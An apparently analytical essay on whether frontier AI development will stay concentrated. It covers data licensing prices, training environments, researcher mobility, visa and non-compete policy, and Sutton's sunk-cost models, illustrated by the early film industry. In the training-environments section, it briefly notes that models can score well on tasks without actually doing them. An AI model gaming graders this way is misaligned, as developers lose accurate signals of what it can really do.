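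Owners of archives increasingly charge for that permission. These are some of the deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas collected from company filings and press reports:

| Seller | Buyer | Material | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | News archive | Over $250 million for five years |
| Reddit | Google | Users' posts | About $60 million a year |
| New York Times | Amazon | News, recipes and sport | $20–25 million a year |
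| Dotdash Meredith | OpenAI | Magazine archives | At least $16 million a year |
| Shutterstock | Meta, OpenAI, Google, Apple | Images and video | $25–30 million per deal |
| HarperCollins | Microsoft | Non-fiction books | $5,000 a title |

Most such licences are non-exclusive, so the seller can license the same archive to other firms. If a newcomer got the same terms, the first four deals would cost it about $150 million a year. That is less than half a percent of what Anthropic now spends on compute.

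Books could cost much more. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over books it had used without permission. Licensing those half a million books at HarperCollins's price would cost $2.5 billion. A rich developer can afford that, but most start-ups would run out of money before they had trained anything.

Data is also hard to buy because a buyer can't judge a dataset without looking at it, and looking at it makes copying possible. Sellers therefore negotiate each deal separately, which favours buyers with lawyers and a reputation to protect. Some payments also tie the seller to the buyer. For example, OpenAI pays News Corp partly in credit for using its models, and the more News Corp builds on them, the harder it becomes to switch.

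### Expert-written tasks and training environments

After the first stage, developers improve a model through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug or filling in a spreadsheet, within software called an environment. A grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, gathered prices from 18 people at environment makers and AI developers. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A copy of a simple website costs around $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

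They also cite an estimate that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute for each task it trains on. A set of 10,000 tasks at $1,000 each would cost $10 million to buy and $24 million to train on. The gap between spending on tasks and spending on compute is much wider at the level of whole companies. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, while projections put OpenAI's research compute for 2026 at around $19 billion.

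These prices come from a few anonymous people, many of whom sell the product. But other evidence also suggests that newcomers can enter the market as buyers. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, counts more than 35 companies selling environments. Mercor, which hires lawyers, doctors and other experts to write and grade tasks, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). About 91 percent of it came from model developers, including young ones such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor is also looking for customers among Chinese developers.

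In 2025 Meta, a large AI developer, paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, then one of the leading sellers of training data. The deal could have cut rivals off from an important input, but other data firms were already growing and filled the gap Scale left. A company that mainly organises experts is much easier to replace than one that makes memory chips.

Developers with more money can still get better data. Barber and Denain's interviewees found it fairly easy to hire experts but hard to manage them and check their work, because models can score well without doing the task. Large developers can afford their own staff for this, and several are bringing the work in-house. A small developer has to trust its supplier or risk wasting compute on bad tasks.

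### Records of what users do

A developer also learns from its own customers, because it can see which answers they reject and what they use its models for. Nobody else has these records, developers rarely sell them, and privacy law limits their transfer.

Hovenkamp, who writes on competition law, describes a feedback loop that worries many regulators, in which people's use of a product produces data, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more people. A company can also use data from one product to improve its others. Google can train AI models on YouTube, Meta on Facebook and Instagram, and SpaceXAI on posts from X.

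Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, argues that dominant companies use data to extend their power across markets, and that regulators miss this when they study one market at a time. By contrast, the Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* points to open and commercial sources of training data and concludes that access to data does not currently keep firms out.

### Gans's three markets

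The economist Joshua Gans helps to separate these claims. Gans (2024), in *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes three markets:

- Training data are what a developer uses to build a model. They mainly affect whether a new firm can enter.
- Input data are what the model needs for a particular answer, such as a customer's medical history or today's stock levels. They mainly affect how well existing firms compete.
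- Predictions are the output that customers pay for. In Gans's terms, a chatbot's answer is a prediction because it uses information the model has to produce information the user lacks.

For Gans, the main question is whether firms can trade data. If they can, a newcomer can buy the data it lacks, and an early lead need not last. But an incumbent has a good reason to refuse, because the buyer might use the data to replace it. Copying the data costs almost nothing, so it is scarce because its owner chooses not to sell it.

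News Corp and Mercor don't sell frontier models, so they lose little by supplying a new developer. OpenAI would be helping a competitor if it sold its conversation records.

Gans's division also shows why some data-sharing rules would not bring in new firms. He reviews economic research on information sharing, which finds that sharing input data changes how hard firms compete but not how many firms there are. A rule that let a customer move its medical records between AI services could therefore lower prices without adding a frontier developer. Court-ordered sharing of search data could add one only if the data helped with training.

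### Does a lead in users feed itself?

The gains from a feedback loop can level off. Suppose that 10 percent more users improve a model enough to attract another 2 percent, who improve it enough to attract 0.4 percent, and so on. The total gain approaches 10 ÷ (1 − 0.2), or 12.5 percent. Growth would continue without limit only if each round attracted at least as many users as the one before.

Diminishing returns make that less likely. According to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, performance improves as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent typically between 0.3 and 0.5. One simple way to read this is that a model's avoidable error falls as:

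error ∝ D^(−0.3)

where D is the amount of data. Suppose a leader has ten units of data and a newcomer has one, and each adds one more. The newcomer's error falls by 19 percent and the leader's by about 3 percent. If the leader's users bring in ten new units while the newcomer gets one, both errors fall by 19 percent, and the newcomer stays just as far behind in proportion. Korinek and Vipra cite Gans's related result that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind, provided the returns fall quickly enough. The exponents come from experiments on large bodies of text, however, and records of experts using a model at work may behave differently.

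The industry's history is evidence against a strong user-data loop. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models, including their use in Microsoft's products, powered 69 percent of the generative AI market. By November 2024, 16 developers had models ranked above the original GPT-4. xAI reached the top three on the same ranking 17 months after its founding. Anthropic had far fewer users than OpenAI for years, yet its model led Epoch AI's index in August 2026. Meta has never led that index, despite having some of the largest stores of user data in the world.

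The 16 developers are only modest evidence, because passing the original GPT-4 more than a year after its release is much easier than matching the current leader. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the number of language model developers rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The number offering the best quality available at some price rose from two to eight over three years. But a firm can be counted in that second group with a cheap model that is far less capable than the best, so the rise mostly shows wider choice for buyers.

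Records of user activity may matter more as AI moves from answering questions to completing long tasks. Barber and Denain cite Cursor, a coding-tool company, as able to turn its users' activity into training tasks. This helps specialists enter the market, but it also gives an advantage to whichever large developer has the most professional customers. Korinek and Vipra, however, judge that user data are not the main source of improvement. Users' payments are probably more important than their data, because a developer can spend the money on compute.

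Firms can respond to the shortage of human text by training on synthetic data, which models or simulations produce. In mathematics, a model can write thousands of solutions and a program can keep the correct ones. Korinek and Vipra cite one outside estimate that about 70 percent of GPT-5's training data would be synthetic. The method works less well for unusual cases and new subjects, where real-world records still matter. Because it uses compute to make up for missing data, it most helps firms that already have compute. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is cheaper but depends on someone else having built that model.

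### Where researchers work and what they earn

People are harder to share than data, since a researcher can work full-time for only one developer. Few people know how to run the largest training jobs. They have to judge whether a result from a small experiment will hold at a thousand times the scale, and whether to stop a run that has started to go wrong. People learn much of this by doing it and find it hard to write down, and only a few companies can afford the runs they would learn it on.

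Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, most developers quite freely shared findings about how they built their models. Korinek and Vipra report that competition has since ended this practice, so a newcomer now has to hire people who know what the leading firms no longer publish. Universities can't easily fill the gap, because the share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to 73 percent in 2022, leaving fewer people to teach the next group.

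Leading developers keep most of the people they hire for at least two years. SignalFire, a venture-capital firm that tracks careers, reported in 2025 that 80 percent of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. These figures cover staff in general, and the most sought-after researchers are a small part of that group. The figures also predate Meta's hiring campaign in the summer of 2025.

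In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman had an interest in making Meta look desperate, and Meta disputed his account. Even at that price, signing bonuses for fifty people would total $5 billion, about half of what Anthropic now spends on compute in a quarter.

Such pay can make sense for a company with enough chips. If a researcher finds a way to get the same results with 1 percent less compute, that saves $400 million a year at a firm that spends $40 billion on compute, and $10 million at one that spends $1 billion. Researchers also like to work where they have plenty of chips and good colleagues, and developers recruit them by offering access to compute. Korinek and Vipra conclude that new entrants often have to pay a premium to hire from the leaders.

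### The people who left to start new developers

People also change firms for reasons other than money. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with its increasingly commercial direction, and within a few years they had overtaken it. xAI hired its first team largely from established laboratories. OpenAI's former chief scientist later founded Safe Superintelligence, and OpenAI's former chief technology officer founded Thinking Machines Lab. Unlike a data centre, the knowledge these people had could move with them to a new firm.

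But only Anthropic among these firms has led the capabilities index, and it began in 2021, when a frontier training run was far cheaper. xAI had Elon Musk's money and built its own data centres. The newer firms have raised billions of dollars, but the leaders spend far more than that in a quarter.

Skilled people can move back from start-ups to large developers. By January 2026, less than a year after Thinking Machines launched publicly, at least three of its co-founders had left for Meta or OpenAI. A large developer can also hire most of a start-up's team instead of buying the company.

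### Non-compete clauses and visas as reforms

Governments could try to open this labour market. The most direct way would be to ban non-compete clauses, which stop employees from joining or founding a rival for some time after they leave.

Hawaii provides the most relevant test, because in 2015 it banned noncompete clauses specifically for technology workers. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022) uses records that link workers to employers to compare the careers of these workers with those of people the ban did not cover. The ban raised mobility by 11 percent and the pay of new hires by 4 percent, so workers moved more but were also more expensive to hire. However, the study covers ordinary technology jobs in a small state.

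*Screening Spinouts?* (Starr, Balasubramanian and Sakakibara, 2018) compared American states and found that where courts enforce non-competes more strictly, fewer people leave to found a firm in their old industry, but the firms they do found tend to start larger and survive longer. A ban on non-competes might therefore produce more start-ups, but the additional ones could be small firms, which are the least likely to be able to fund a frontier model.

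A national ban on non-competes would change little for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, because all four have their headquarters in California, which already refuses to enforce non-competes. Employees' freedom to leave helped make Anthropic possible, but it has not prevented concentration. The US Federal Trade Commission adopted a national ban in 2024, but a federal court struck it down before it took effect, and the agency dropped its appeal in September 2025. British courts still enforce reasonable non-competes, so a ban there could matter more for Google DeepMind's staff in London.

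Immigration rules affect how many skilled people a country's firms can choose from. The H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, has an annual limit of 85,000 for companies. In September 2025 President Trump added a $100,000 charge to most new applications for workers who are abroad, initially for one year. For the 2026 draw, the government replaced the equal-odds lottery with one that favours higher-paid jobs.

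Both changes favor rich employers. A $100,000 charge is tiny compared with a leading researcher's pay at Meta but a serious expense for a start-up hiring its tenth engineer. Start-ups also pay partly in shares, which don't count as wages in the lottery. The most distinguished researchers can avoid the lottery through the O-1 visa, which has no annual limit, so the rules probably matter most for the less famous people a new firm could afford.

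Unlike a ban on non-competes, easier visas would increase the supply of researchers. That should eventually hold down pay, but training someone for frontier work takes years, and the same rich firms would make the same offers to newcomers with scarce skills. Tighter visa rules may help developers in other countries. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work, so a country can build a strong team largely at home.

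People who move between firms spread knowledge, but they can create another frontier developer only if they can get compute. Without it, they can found a good specialist company or wait for a better offer.

### If AI does the research

Developers already use AI to write code and run experiments. In 2024, Google reported that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. This self-reported figure measures the volume of code, which can grow much faster than the pace of discovery.

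Korinek and Vipra describe another possible feedback loop, in which the developer with the best internal model makes faster progress on the next one, and that model speeds up work on the one after it. The leader would pull away unless progress became harder quickly enough to cancel the gain. In their extreme case, a model improves itself without human help, and one company leaves all the others behind.

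So far no leading developer has pulled away from the others in this way. Different developers have held the lead in turn, and each has had little time to use a better model before a rival matched it. Research also requires experiments. If AI proposes a hundred times as many ideas but the developer has chips to test only twice as many, it will have to delay testing most of them.

AI could help newcomers for a while if the leaders sell access to their best models. A start-up with twenty researchers might then do work that once needed two hundred. But a leader can use a new model internally before releasing it, and the OECD warns that developers may give the most capable models only to selected customers. Korinek and Vipra suggest ensuring outsiders get quick access to these models and requiring developers to share research results.

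Each AI researcher would also need computing power to run. A developer with ten times as many chips could run about ten times as many copies of the same model, so an advantage in computing power would also become an advantage in research capacity. A ban on non-compete agreements would then do much less to help new firms enter the market, because human researchers who quit could not take the AI researchers or their chips with them.

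## Why a bigger or more open market may not hold more firms

The economist John Sutton argued in his 1991 book, *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, that a larger market has room for more firms in some industries but not in others. The difference depends on an industry's sunk costs, the money a firm can't get back if it leaves. Market-opening reforms are often based on the assumption that a larger market will have room for more AI developers. A developer that sells in fifty countries can spread its training costs over more customers than one that sells in five, so more developers should be able to cover those costs.

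Some sunk costs, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory, are exogenous. Technology fixes them, and every entrant pays the same. Others, such as research and advertising, are endogenous. Firms choose how much to spend on them and can spend more to outdo their rivals.

### When every firm pays the same entry cost

Suppose customers spend a total of S on a product, and N identical firms can each make it at a running cost of c per unit. Each firm decides how much to produce, and the price adjusts until everything sells. Economists call this Cournot competition. If total output is Q, the price is S/Q, and a firm that makes q units earns the following before its entry cost:

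profit = (S/Q)q − cq

An extra unit sells for S/Q, but it also lowers the price of everything else the firm sells, which costs the firm Sq/Q². The firm expands until its net gain from one more unit equals the running cost:

S/Q − Sq/Q² = c

Because the firms are identical, Q = Nq. Substituting this gives a price of cN/(N − 1) and an output of S(N − 1)/(N²c) per firm. Multiplying that output by the gap between price and running cost gives:

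profit per firm = S/N²

Profit falls with the square of N because each newcomer takes customers from the others and also pushes down the price.

Firms keep entering as long as this profit covers the entry cost F. Entry therefore stops when S/N² = F, or:

N = √(S/F)

If two countries don't trade with each other and each has S/F = 9, each has three firms, for a total of six. If they remove every barrier between them, the joint market has S/F = 18. The square root of 18 is about 4.2, so only four of the six firms survive. If all six stayed, each would earn only half its entry cost.

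Buyers still gain, because they can choose among four firms instead of three and the price falls by 11 percent, from 1.5 times the running cost to 1.33 times. *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria* (2019), a handbook chapter on these models, adds that free entry brings in too many firms when products are identical. This happens because part of each newcomer's profit comes from customers it takes from other firms, though a larger market reduces the resulting waste.

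The number of firms also depends on how hard they compete on price. With S/F = 9, a cartel that kept nearly all its revenue as profit could support almost nine firms. If firms with identical products instead undercut one another until price fell to the running cost (Bertrand competition), only one firm would enter, because a second could never recover F. Breaking up a cartel can therefore reduce both prices and the number of firms.

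### When firms can spend more to be better

In Sutton's second case, each firm also chooses its product's quality, u. Reaching that quality costs F₀uᵇ up front, while the running cost stays at c. Raising quality by 1 percent raises the up-front cost by about b percent. Buyers choose the product with the most quality per dollar.

1. Products can sell side by side only if they offer equal quality per dollar, so a product that is twice as good sells for twice as much. Repeating the Cournot calculation with these prices gives each firm a profit, before the cost of quality, of S times the square of its share of sales. With N equal firms, this is S/N², as before.

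2. If one firm's quality is r times that of its N − 1 rivals, its share is:

   share = 1 − (N − 1)/[1 + (N − 1)r]

   When r = 1, the share is 1/N.

3. Starting from equal quality, a firm that improves by 1 percent raises its share by (N − 1)²/N² percentage points. Its profit rises by 1 percent of 2S(N − 1)²/N³. The improvement costs it 1 percent of bF, where F is its present spending on quality. Firms keep improving until the gain and the cost are equal:

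   bF = 2S(N − 1)²/N³

4. Entry stops when profit just covers spending, so F = S/N².

5. Putting this value of F into the equation in step 3 and dividing both sides by S/N² gives b = 2(N − 1)²/N, or:

   N + 1/N − 2 = b/2

The number of firms in the solution does not depend on the size of the market, S. With b = 8/3, it is three in any market large enough to support them. With b = 10, it is about 6.9, which in practice means six.

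Ellickson (2000), in *Vertical Product Differentiation and Competition in the Supermarket Industry*, works through Sutton's 1991 model, in which firms pay a flat entry fee as well as the cost of quality. The fee matters less as the market grows, and in a very large market the number of firms satisfies 2N² − (4 + b)N + 2 = 0. Dividing by 2N gives the equation in step 5. If the fee is low enough, the number of firms can rise above this limit and then fall as the market keeps growing.

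Suppose now that b = 8/3 and the two countries each start with S/F₀ = 9, so each has three firms selling at the basic quality, u = 1. After the merger, only three of the six firms survive. Each spends twice as much as before, which makes its product about 30 percent better, and the price stays the same. Buyers therefore gain more than they did with a fixed entry cost, when the merger gave them 12.5 percent more product for their money.

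A larger market increases the reward for having the better product, because the same improvement wins more sales. Every firm therefore spends more on quality, and the extra spending uses up the revenue that could have supported more firms.

Ellickson proves that the same result holds if firms spend the money on lowering running costs instead of improving the product, so it would also apply to AI developers that spend heavily on making their models cheaper to run.

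### A floor under concentration

The exact number of firms depends on assumptions such as competition in quantities and identical firms. Sutton also proved a more general result under much weaker assumptions.

Suppose that a firm spending K times as much as any rival can always earn at least δS before paying for that spending. Let s be the largest firm's share of sales. No firm can go on spending more than its revenue, so no firm spends more than sS. A newcomer could then outspend everyone K times over for at most KsS. If δS is more than that, the newcomer makes a profit by entering, and the market has not yet settled. Once it has settled:

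s ≥ δ/K

For example, if a firm that spends three times as much as any other always earns at least 30 percent of the market's total sales, the largest firm's share must be at least 10 percent, however big the market is. That 10 percent is the 30 percent share divided by the spending multiple of three, a ratio Sutton later called alpha. Times Higher Education's *Technological concentrations*, a review of his second book, describes alpha as the extent to which a firm can benefit from its research spending.

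The theorem gives only a minimum level of concentration, and the actual level can be much higher. Sutton's approach is designed to explain differences between industries, as he says in his survey *Market Structure* (2007), so it is poorly suited to forecasting how many firms one industry will have.

Some forms of competition put no floor on concentration. *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria* works through a model by Richard Schmalensee in which the price is fixed and firms compete only through advertising. A firm's market share is its advertising raised to the power g, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all firms, so g measures how strongly buyers respond to advertising. If g is greater than 1, the number of firms approaches g/(g − 1) as the market grows, which is three firms at g = 1.5 and six at g = 1.2. If g is 1 or less, the number of firms grows without limit, so concentration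 has no floor.

### Evidence from other industries

Sutton tested his theory on twenty food and drink markets in six countries. According to Ellickson, Sutton and later Robinson and Chiang (1996) found that concentration in industries with endogenous sunk costs falls steadily towards a floor as markets grow. Symeonidis found that larger markets in British manufacturing were less concentrated where sunk costs were exogenous, but that this link did not hold where firms spent heavily on advertising or research. He also found that tougher price competition raised concentration in both types of industry, as the theory predicts.

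One weakness of comparing industries is that a brewery and a sugar refinery differ in many ways besides their advertising. Ellickson avoided this problem by studying American food retailing, where each metropolitan area is a separate market, so one industry provides hundreds of comparisons. Supermarkets compete by offering a wider range of products, which requires larger stores and better distribution systems, while small grocery stores compete mainly on location. If Sutton is right, only the supermarket business should stay concentrated among a few firms even in big cities.

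Ellickson calculated the combined share of the four largest firms in each area and estimated the lowest share possible in markets of each size. In both 1972 and 1998, this minimum levelled off above 30 percent for supermarkets in the largest markets, but fell below 10 percent for grocery stores.

He then looked at individual supermarkets in 320 metropolitan areas. The four leading firms had 70 to 80 percent of sales in small and large areas alike, and their stores were about two-thirds larger than other firms'. Bigger cities had more supermarket companies, but the additional ones were small. Counting all companies would therefore make the industry look more open in larger markets, even though the number of leaders was the same. Likewise, the OECD's count of language-model developers could be growing without any increase in the number of leading ones.

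The leading supermarkets also competed directly with one another. One company owned all the leading firms' stores in only 303 of the 3,355 postal areas that had at least two such stores. When rivals' nearby stores were 10 percent larger, a leading firm's own stores were about 2 percent larger. In Sutton's original model, a firm would respond to a better rival by investing slightly less. Ellickson explains the difference by arguing that better supermarkets persuade people to spend more on groceries, so the market grows and keeping up with rivals is profitable.

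This is strong evidence for the theory, but it comes from comparing cities of different sizes at one time, whereas opening a market affects existing firms over years. Store size also has physical limits that research budgets don't.

Results for chemicals are more mixed. In *Innovation and Market Structure*, Marín and Siotis divided the industry into very narrow product markets, measured how research-intensive each was, and found strong support for Sutton. But Lieberman studied 31 chemical products in *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries* and found that, at a given market size and cost of entry, products with a higher ratio of sunk to variable costs had more producers.

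Both findings can be right. A standard chemical is much the same whoever makes it, so a firm can't win the market by spending more on quality. Lieberman's result fits a different effect of sunk costs, in which a firm that can't recover the cost of its plant has little reason to close it. Long-term computing contracts could affect AI developers in the same way, since a developer committed to paying for capacity will probably keep training and selling models even when profits are poor.

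### How steep the cost of quality is in AI

In the model, a product that is 1 percent better sells for 1 percent more. For AI, b is therefore the percentage increase in up-front spending that would let a developer charge 1 percent more for the same use.

Korinek and Vipra describe the scaling laws that developers use to predict how much a model will improve with more training compute. Leading developers increased training compute by a factor of 4.1 a year over 15 years, and their spending on it grew about threefold a year. If capability rises with compute raised to the power a, cost rises with capability raised to the power 1/a, so b = 1/a. For example, if doubling compute improves a model by 7 percent, a is about 0.1 and b is 10.

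| b | Improvement from doubling the spending | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2 |
| 8/3 | 30% | 3 |
| 5 | 15% | 4.3 |
| 10 | 7% | 6.9 |
| 20 | 3.5% | 11.9 |

The number of firms rises with b because a high b makes it expensive to pull ahead. A developer that doubled its spending and got a model only 3.5 percent better would win few extra customers. Firms would therefore spend less, and each would need less revenue to cover its costs.

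But slow returns to compute don't guarantee many firms, because buyers may pay a lot for a small improvement. Suppose a model that is 1 percent more capable is worth t percent more to them. The number of firms then depends on b/t instead of b. With b = 10, there is room for about seven firms if t = 1, about four if t = 2, and almost twelve if t = 0.5.

Long tasks probably have a high t. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 100-step task without error 37 percent of the time. At 99.5 percent a step, it succeeds 61 percent of the time, and a company that wants to leave the model working overnight would pay much more for it. An older model may be just as useful for summarising an email. As AI takes on longer tasks, the part of the market where buyers pay much more for the best model could grow, and fewer firms could be able to compete for it.

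Nobody can yet reliably estimate b or t for frontier AI. Developers publish their prices, but not what customers would have paid for a better or worse model. Working backwards from the number of firms doesn't help much either. Three equal firms imply a b/t of 2.7, five imply 6.4 and eight imply 12.3, and in late 2026 there is a case for any of the three counts. The calculation also holds only if entry has finished and firms break even, but investors are still funding some developers' losses in the hope of later profits.

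The number of firms a market can hold also depends on whether better quality raises up-front costs or running costs. *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria* describes an earlier result by Shaked and Sutton for cases where better quality costs more up front but little more per unit. Competition then pushes the price of the best products down towards that of the worst, buyers abandon the worst, and only a few firms survive. Training a better model fits this case, but having a model work longer on each answer doesn't, because the developer must pay for the extra chip time. The more quality comes from this longer work, the more room there is for cheaper, weaker models alongside the best ones.

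### Economies of scale, tipping and natural monopoly

Korinek and Vipra reach a more worrying conclusion from developers' costs, which they divide into three parts: a very large cost to train the base model, a smaller cost to adapt it to each use, and a low cost to run it. Google's training compute for Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost an estimated $130 million, regardless of how many people used the model. A developer with more customers therefore has a lower average cost (economies of scale). Developers also benefit from economies of scope, because the same base model can edit text, plan holidays and check code.

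A natural monopoly is a market where one firm can cover its fixed costs but a second could not. Korinek and Vipra argue that soaring training costs quickly reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support, which pushes it towards natural monopoly. They think developers recognised this, and that it helped bring about the 2024 deals in which large technology companies absorbed much of the start-ups Inflection AI, Adept and Character.ai. But the market is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra say it's unclear whether it will grow faster than training costs.

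In the formula N = √(S/F), the number of firms a market can hold (N) depends on the ratio of its sales (S) to the fixed cost of entry (F). If the entry cost triples every year while sales double, a market with room for nine firms has room for about three after five years. If both triple every year, the number stays at nine.

Sutton's second case suggests that training costs are rising largely because the market is growing. Developers spend more because they expect more revenue, so spending can't outpace revenue indefinitely. On this view, the industry settles at a few firms rather than one. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute is rising, which is currently some evidence against the number of firms shrinking. But Anthropic is one of the most successful developers, and the ratio would be very different for a firm losing customers.

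Tipping is another way to reach one dominant firm. A market tips when a small lead keeps growing until one firm has nearly everything. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the online platforms of the early 2000s, where many firms competed at a loss for years and one or a few then survived to earn monopoly profits. They list four causes:

- Economies of scale and scope are at least as important in AI as they were for platforms.
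- Network effects, which make a product more useful as more people join, are much weaker. Someone using ChatGPT gains little when a neighbour signs up.
- Feedback from user data plays a part in both.
- Users' reluctance to switch helps whichever firm is already ahead.

Korinek and Vipra's evidence from November 2024 shows close competition, not a market that had tipped to one firm. In blind comparisons by users, OpenAI's best model beat the second-ranked developer's about 55 percent of the time and the fourth-ranked developer's about 58 percent. The top four developers had all released or updated their best models within the previous three months. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating text by 92 percent in less than 20 months. Many observers thought prices barely covered running costs, a situation Korinek and Vipra describe as close to Bertrand competition.

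They see no need to worry about concentration as long as this rivalry lasts. But if prices cover only running costs, developers have no revenue left to pay for training, and in the fixed-cost model such a market can hold only one firm. The 2024 price war was good for buyers, but it could not have lasted with so many developers unless investors kept paying for training.

Prices have since moved well above running costs, at least at one leading developer. Serving customers cost Anthropic about 15 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, compared with the 67 percent that running costs would take in Cournot competition among three firms. Softer price competition leaves more money for training, so the market can hold more firms, but a chip shortage may be keeping prices high temporarily.

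Even a natural monopoly can charge a competitive price if entry and exit are easy enough. In the theory of contestable markets, the threat of entry keeps the price down because a newcomer could buy equipment, undercut the monopolist, then resell the equipment and leave with a profit before the monopolist could react. Suppose a machine lasts five years and costs f for each year of its life. If a newcomer can resell it at full value after one year, it has to earn only f in that year to break even. If it can recover half the remaining value, it has to earn 3f, and if it can recover nothing, it has to earn 5f. The less a newcomer can recover, the more the monopolist can charge without attracting entry.

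Data centres have kept their value well lately, as SpaceXAI's rental of Colossus 1 to Anthropic shows, but the money spent on research and training runs is much harder to recover. The theory also requires that a newcomer can enter before existing firms cut their prices. An AI developer can change its prices in a day, while a newcomer needs many months to train a model. The threat of entry therefore does little to restrain frontier developers' prices.

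### What would make room for more firms

Imitation reduces the reward for pulling ahead. To add it to Sutton's model, suppose that when one firm improves its product by 1 percent, its rivals' products improve by c₁ percent at no cost to them. The firm's lead grows by only 1 − c₁ percent, so its gain from improving shrinks in the same proportion. The rest of the derivation is unchanged, and the result is:

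N + 1/N − 2 = b/[2(1 − c₁)]

With b = 8/3, there is room for three firms without copying, about four if rivals copy half of each improvement, and about fifteen if they copy 90 percent. Copying makes room for more firms at every market size, but a larger market still doesn't add any, because S does not appear in the equation. Copying also reduces investment. When rivals copy half of each improvement, each firm spends less than half as much on quality as it would without copying. In practice, copies arrive late, and a leader that earns enough before they arrive still has a reason to invest.

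Firms might also choose to keep spending on research or advertising low. Nocke (1999), in *Industry structure and the dynamics of competition*, asks whether they could do so because each expects the others to respond to any increase by spending more themselves. Such restraint would leave revenue to support more firms. AI developers show little sign of it, since their spending on compute is growing fast.

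Specialised products can lower the floor on the largest firm's share because the best product no longer attracts customers from the whole market. In the earlier example, a firm that spent three times as much as any other earned 30 percent of total sales, so the largest firm had at least 10 percent. If the market consisted of ten equal uses, and success in one brought no customers in the others, the same spending would earn only 3 percent of total sales. The floor would fall to 1 percent, though each use could still have only a few suppliers.

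A larger market may not bring in more products, even when those products differ. In a model from Martin (2009), *Microfoundations for the Linear Demand Product Differentiation Model, with Applications*, firms sell different varieties and choose their sunk costs, but the number of varieties doesn't depend on the number of consumers. AI's economies of scope also put specialists at a disadvantage. A company that trains a model only for law has to earn back its costs from lawyers, while a general developer can spread its costs over every profession. The specialist is safest where it has data or customers that the general developer can't get.

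Lower training costs alone don't make room for more firms at the frontier. If better methods halve the cost of every level of quality, F₀ halves, but N stays the same because F₀ doesn't appear in its equation. The leading firms spend as much as before and build better models. N also wouldn't change if a government paid half of every developer's bill. Cheaper training does let more firms build a model as good as last year's best, so buyers with modest needs get more suppliers. It would make room for more firms at the frontier only if each further improvement also became harder to achieve, which would raise b, or if buyers stopped paying much extra for the best model.

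## Industries that stayed concentrated after they were opened

Some industries that governments opened to competition still have only a few leading firms. Escalating spending, as described in Sutton's theory, may be the reason. Alternatively, an established firm may control something that every rival needs, or the new firms may disappear through mergers. A remedy for one of these causes may do nothing about another.

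| Cause | What the history should show | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating spending on quality | Leaders' up-front spending climbs as the market grows, and firms that can't match it fail or stay small | Cheaper or faster imitation |
| Control of a bottleneck | Entrants do well where they can get the scarce facility and badly elsewhere | An access duty or a second facility |
| Mergers after entry | The number of firms rises after opening, then falls as they buy one another | Merger control |

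Film, airlines, local telephony, large aircraft and memory chips all stayed concentrated, which makes them useful for studying these causes but not for estimating how often opening a market fails. Suppose governments open 100 industries and 20 stay concentrated. A study of five of those 20 would find a failure rate of 100 percent, although the true rate is 20 percent. In American road haulage, by contrast, the number of licensed carriers roughly doubled within a decade after Congress deregulated the industry in 1980. A new haulier needs little more than a lorry, which it can resell if the business fails.

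### Film, 1890 to 1927

European companies made about half of the films released in the United States between 1903 and 1910. By the end of the First World War they made about 5 percent, and their share has never recovered. *The Decline and Fall of the European Film Industry* (Bakker 2003) uses Sutton's theory to explain why.

Two barriers to the American market fell during this period. A trust led by Thomas Edison tried to monopolise film distribution, but independent companies defied it, the Department of Justice prosecuted it, and by 1912 it had lost much of its power. The United States also cut its duty on 1,000 feet of finished film from $160 in 1909 to $97 in 1913 and $57 in 1922, in 1982 dollars.

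At first the film industry had many producers, and in April 1910 the largest, Vitagraph, released only about 8 percent of new films. Most films lasted 15 minutes or less, and they cost between $550 and $1,100 each to make in 1909, in 1927 dollars. Then some producers began making feature films, which were much longer and had famous actors. The average Fox feature cost $13,000 in 1914 and $106,000 in 1927, in 1913 dollars. Fox's total spending on production rose from $92,000 in 1914 to $4 million in 1917.

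In 1915 a distribution manager calculated that a cinema could make more money by spending more on film rental and advertising. A cinema that showed an ordinary feature each day took in $300 and kept $125. If it doubled its spending on rental and advertising, an extra $75 a day, it could show a well-publicised, high-quality film for a week, take in $550 a day and keep $300.

Producers had little reason to make such films while cinemas kept the extra money. Paramount, which became the market leader, changed this by giving producers 65 percent of rental income instead of the usual flat fee. Producers then earned more from more popular films, so it made sense to spend more on making them.

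Bakker finds that the four largest producers' combined share of the American film market fell as the market grew, then stopped falling at about 20 percent in the mid-1910s and began to rise. Eight companies eventually dominated, while many others had spent heavily and failed. Triangle, for example, spent about $30,000 a picture when Paramount was spending $65,000 to $75,000, and it went into receivership in 1919.

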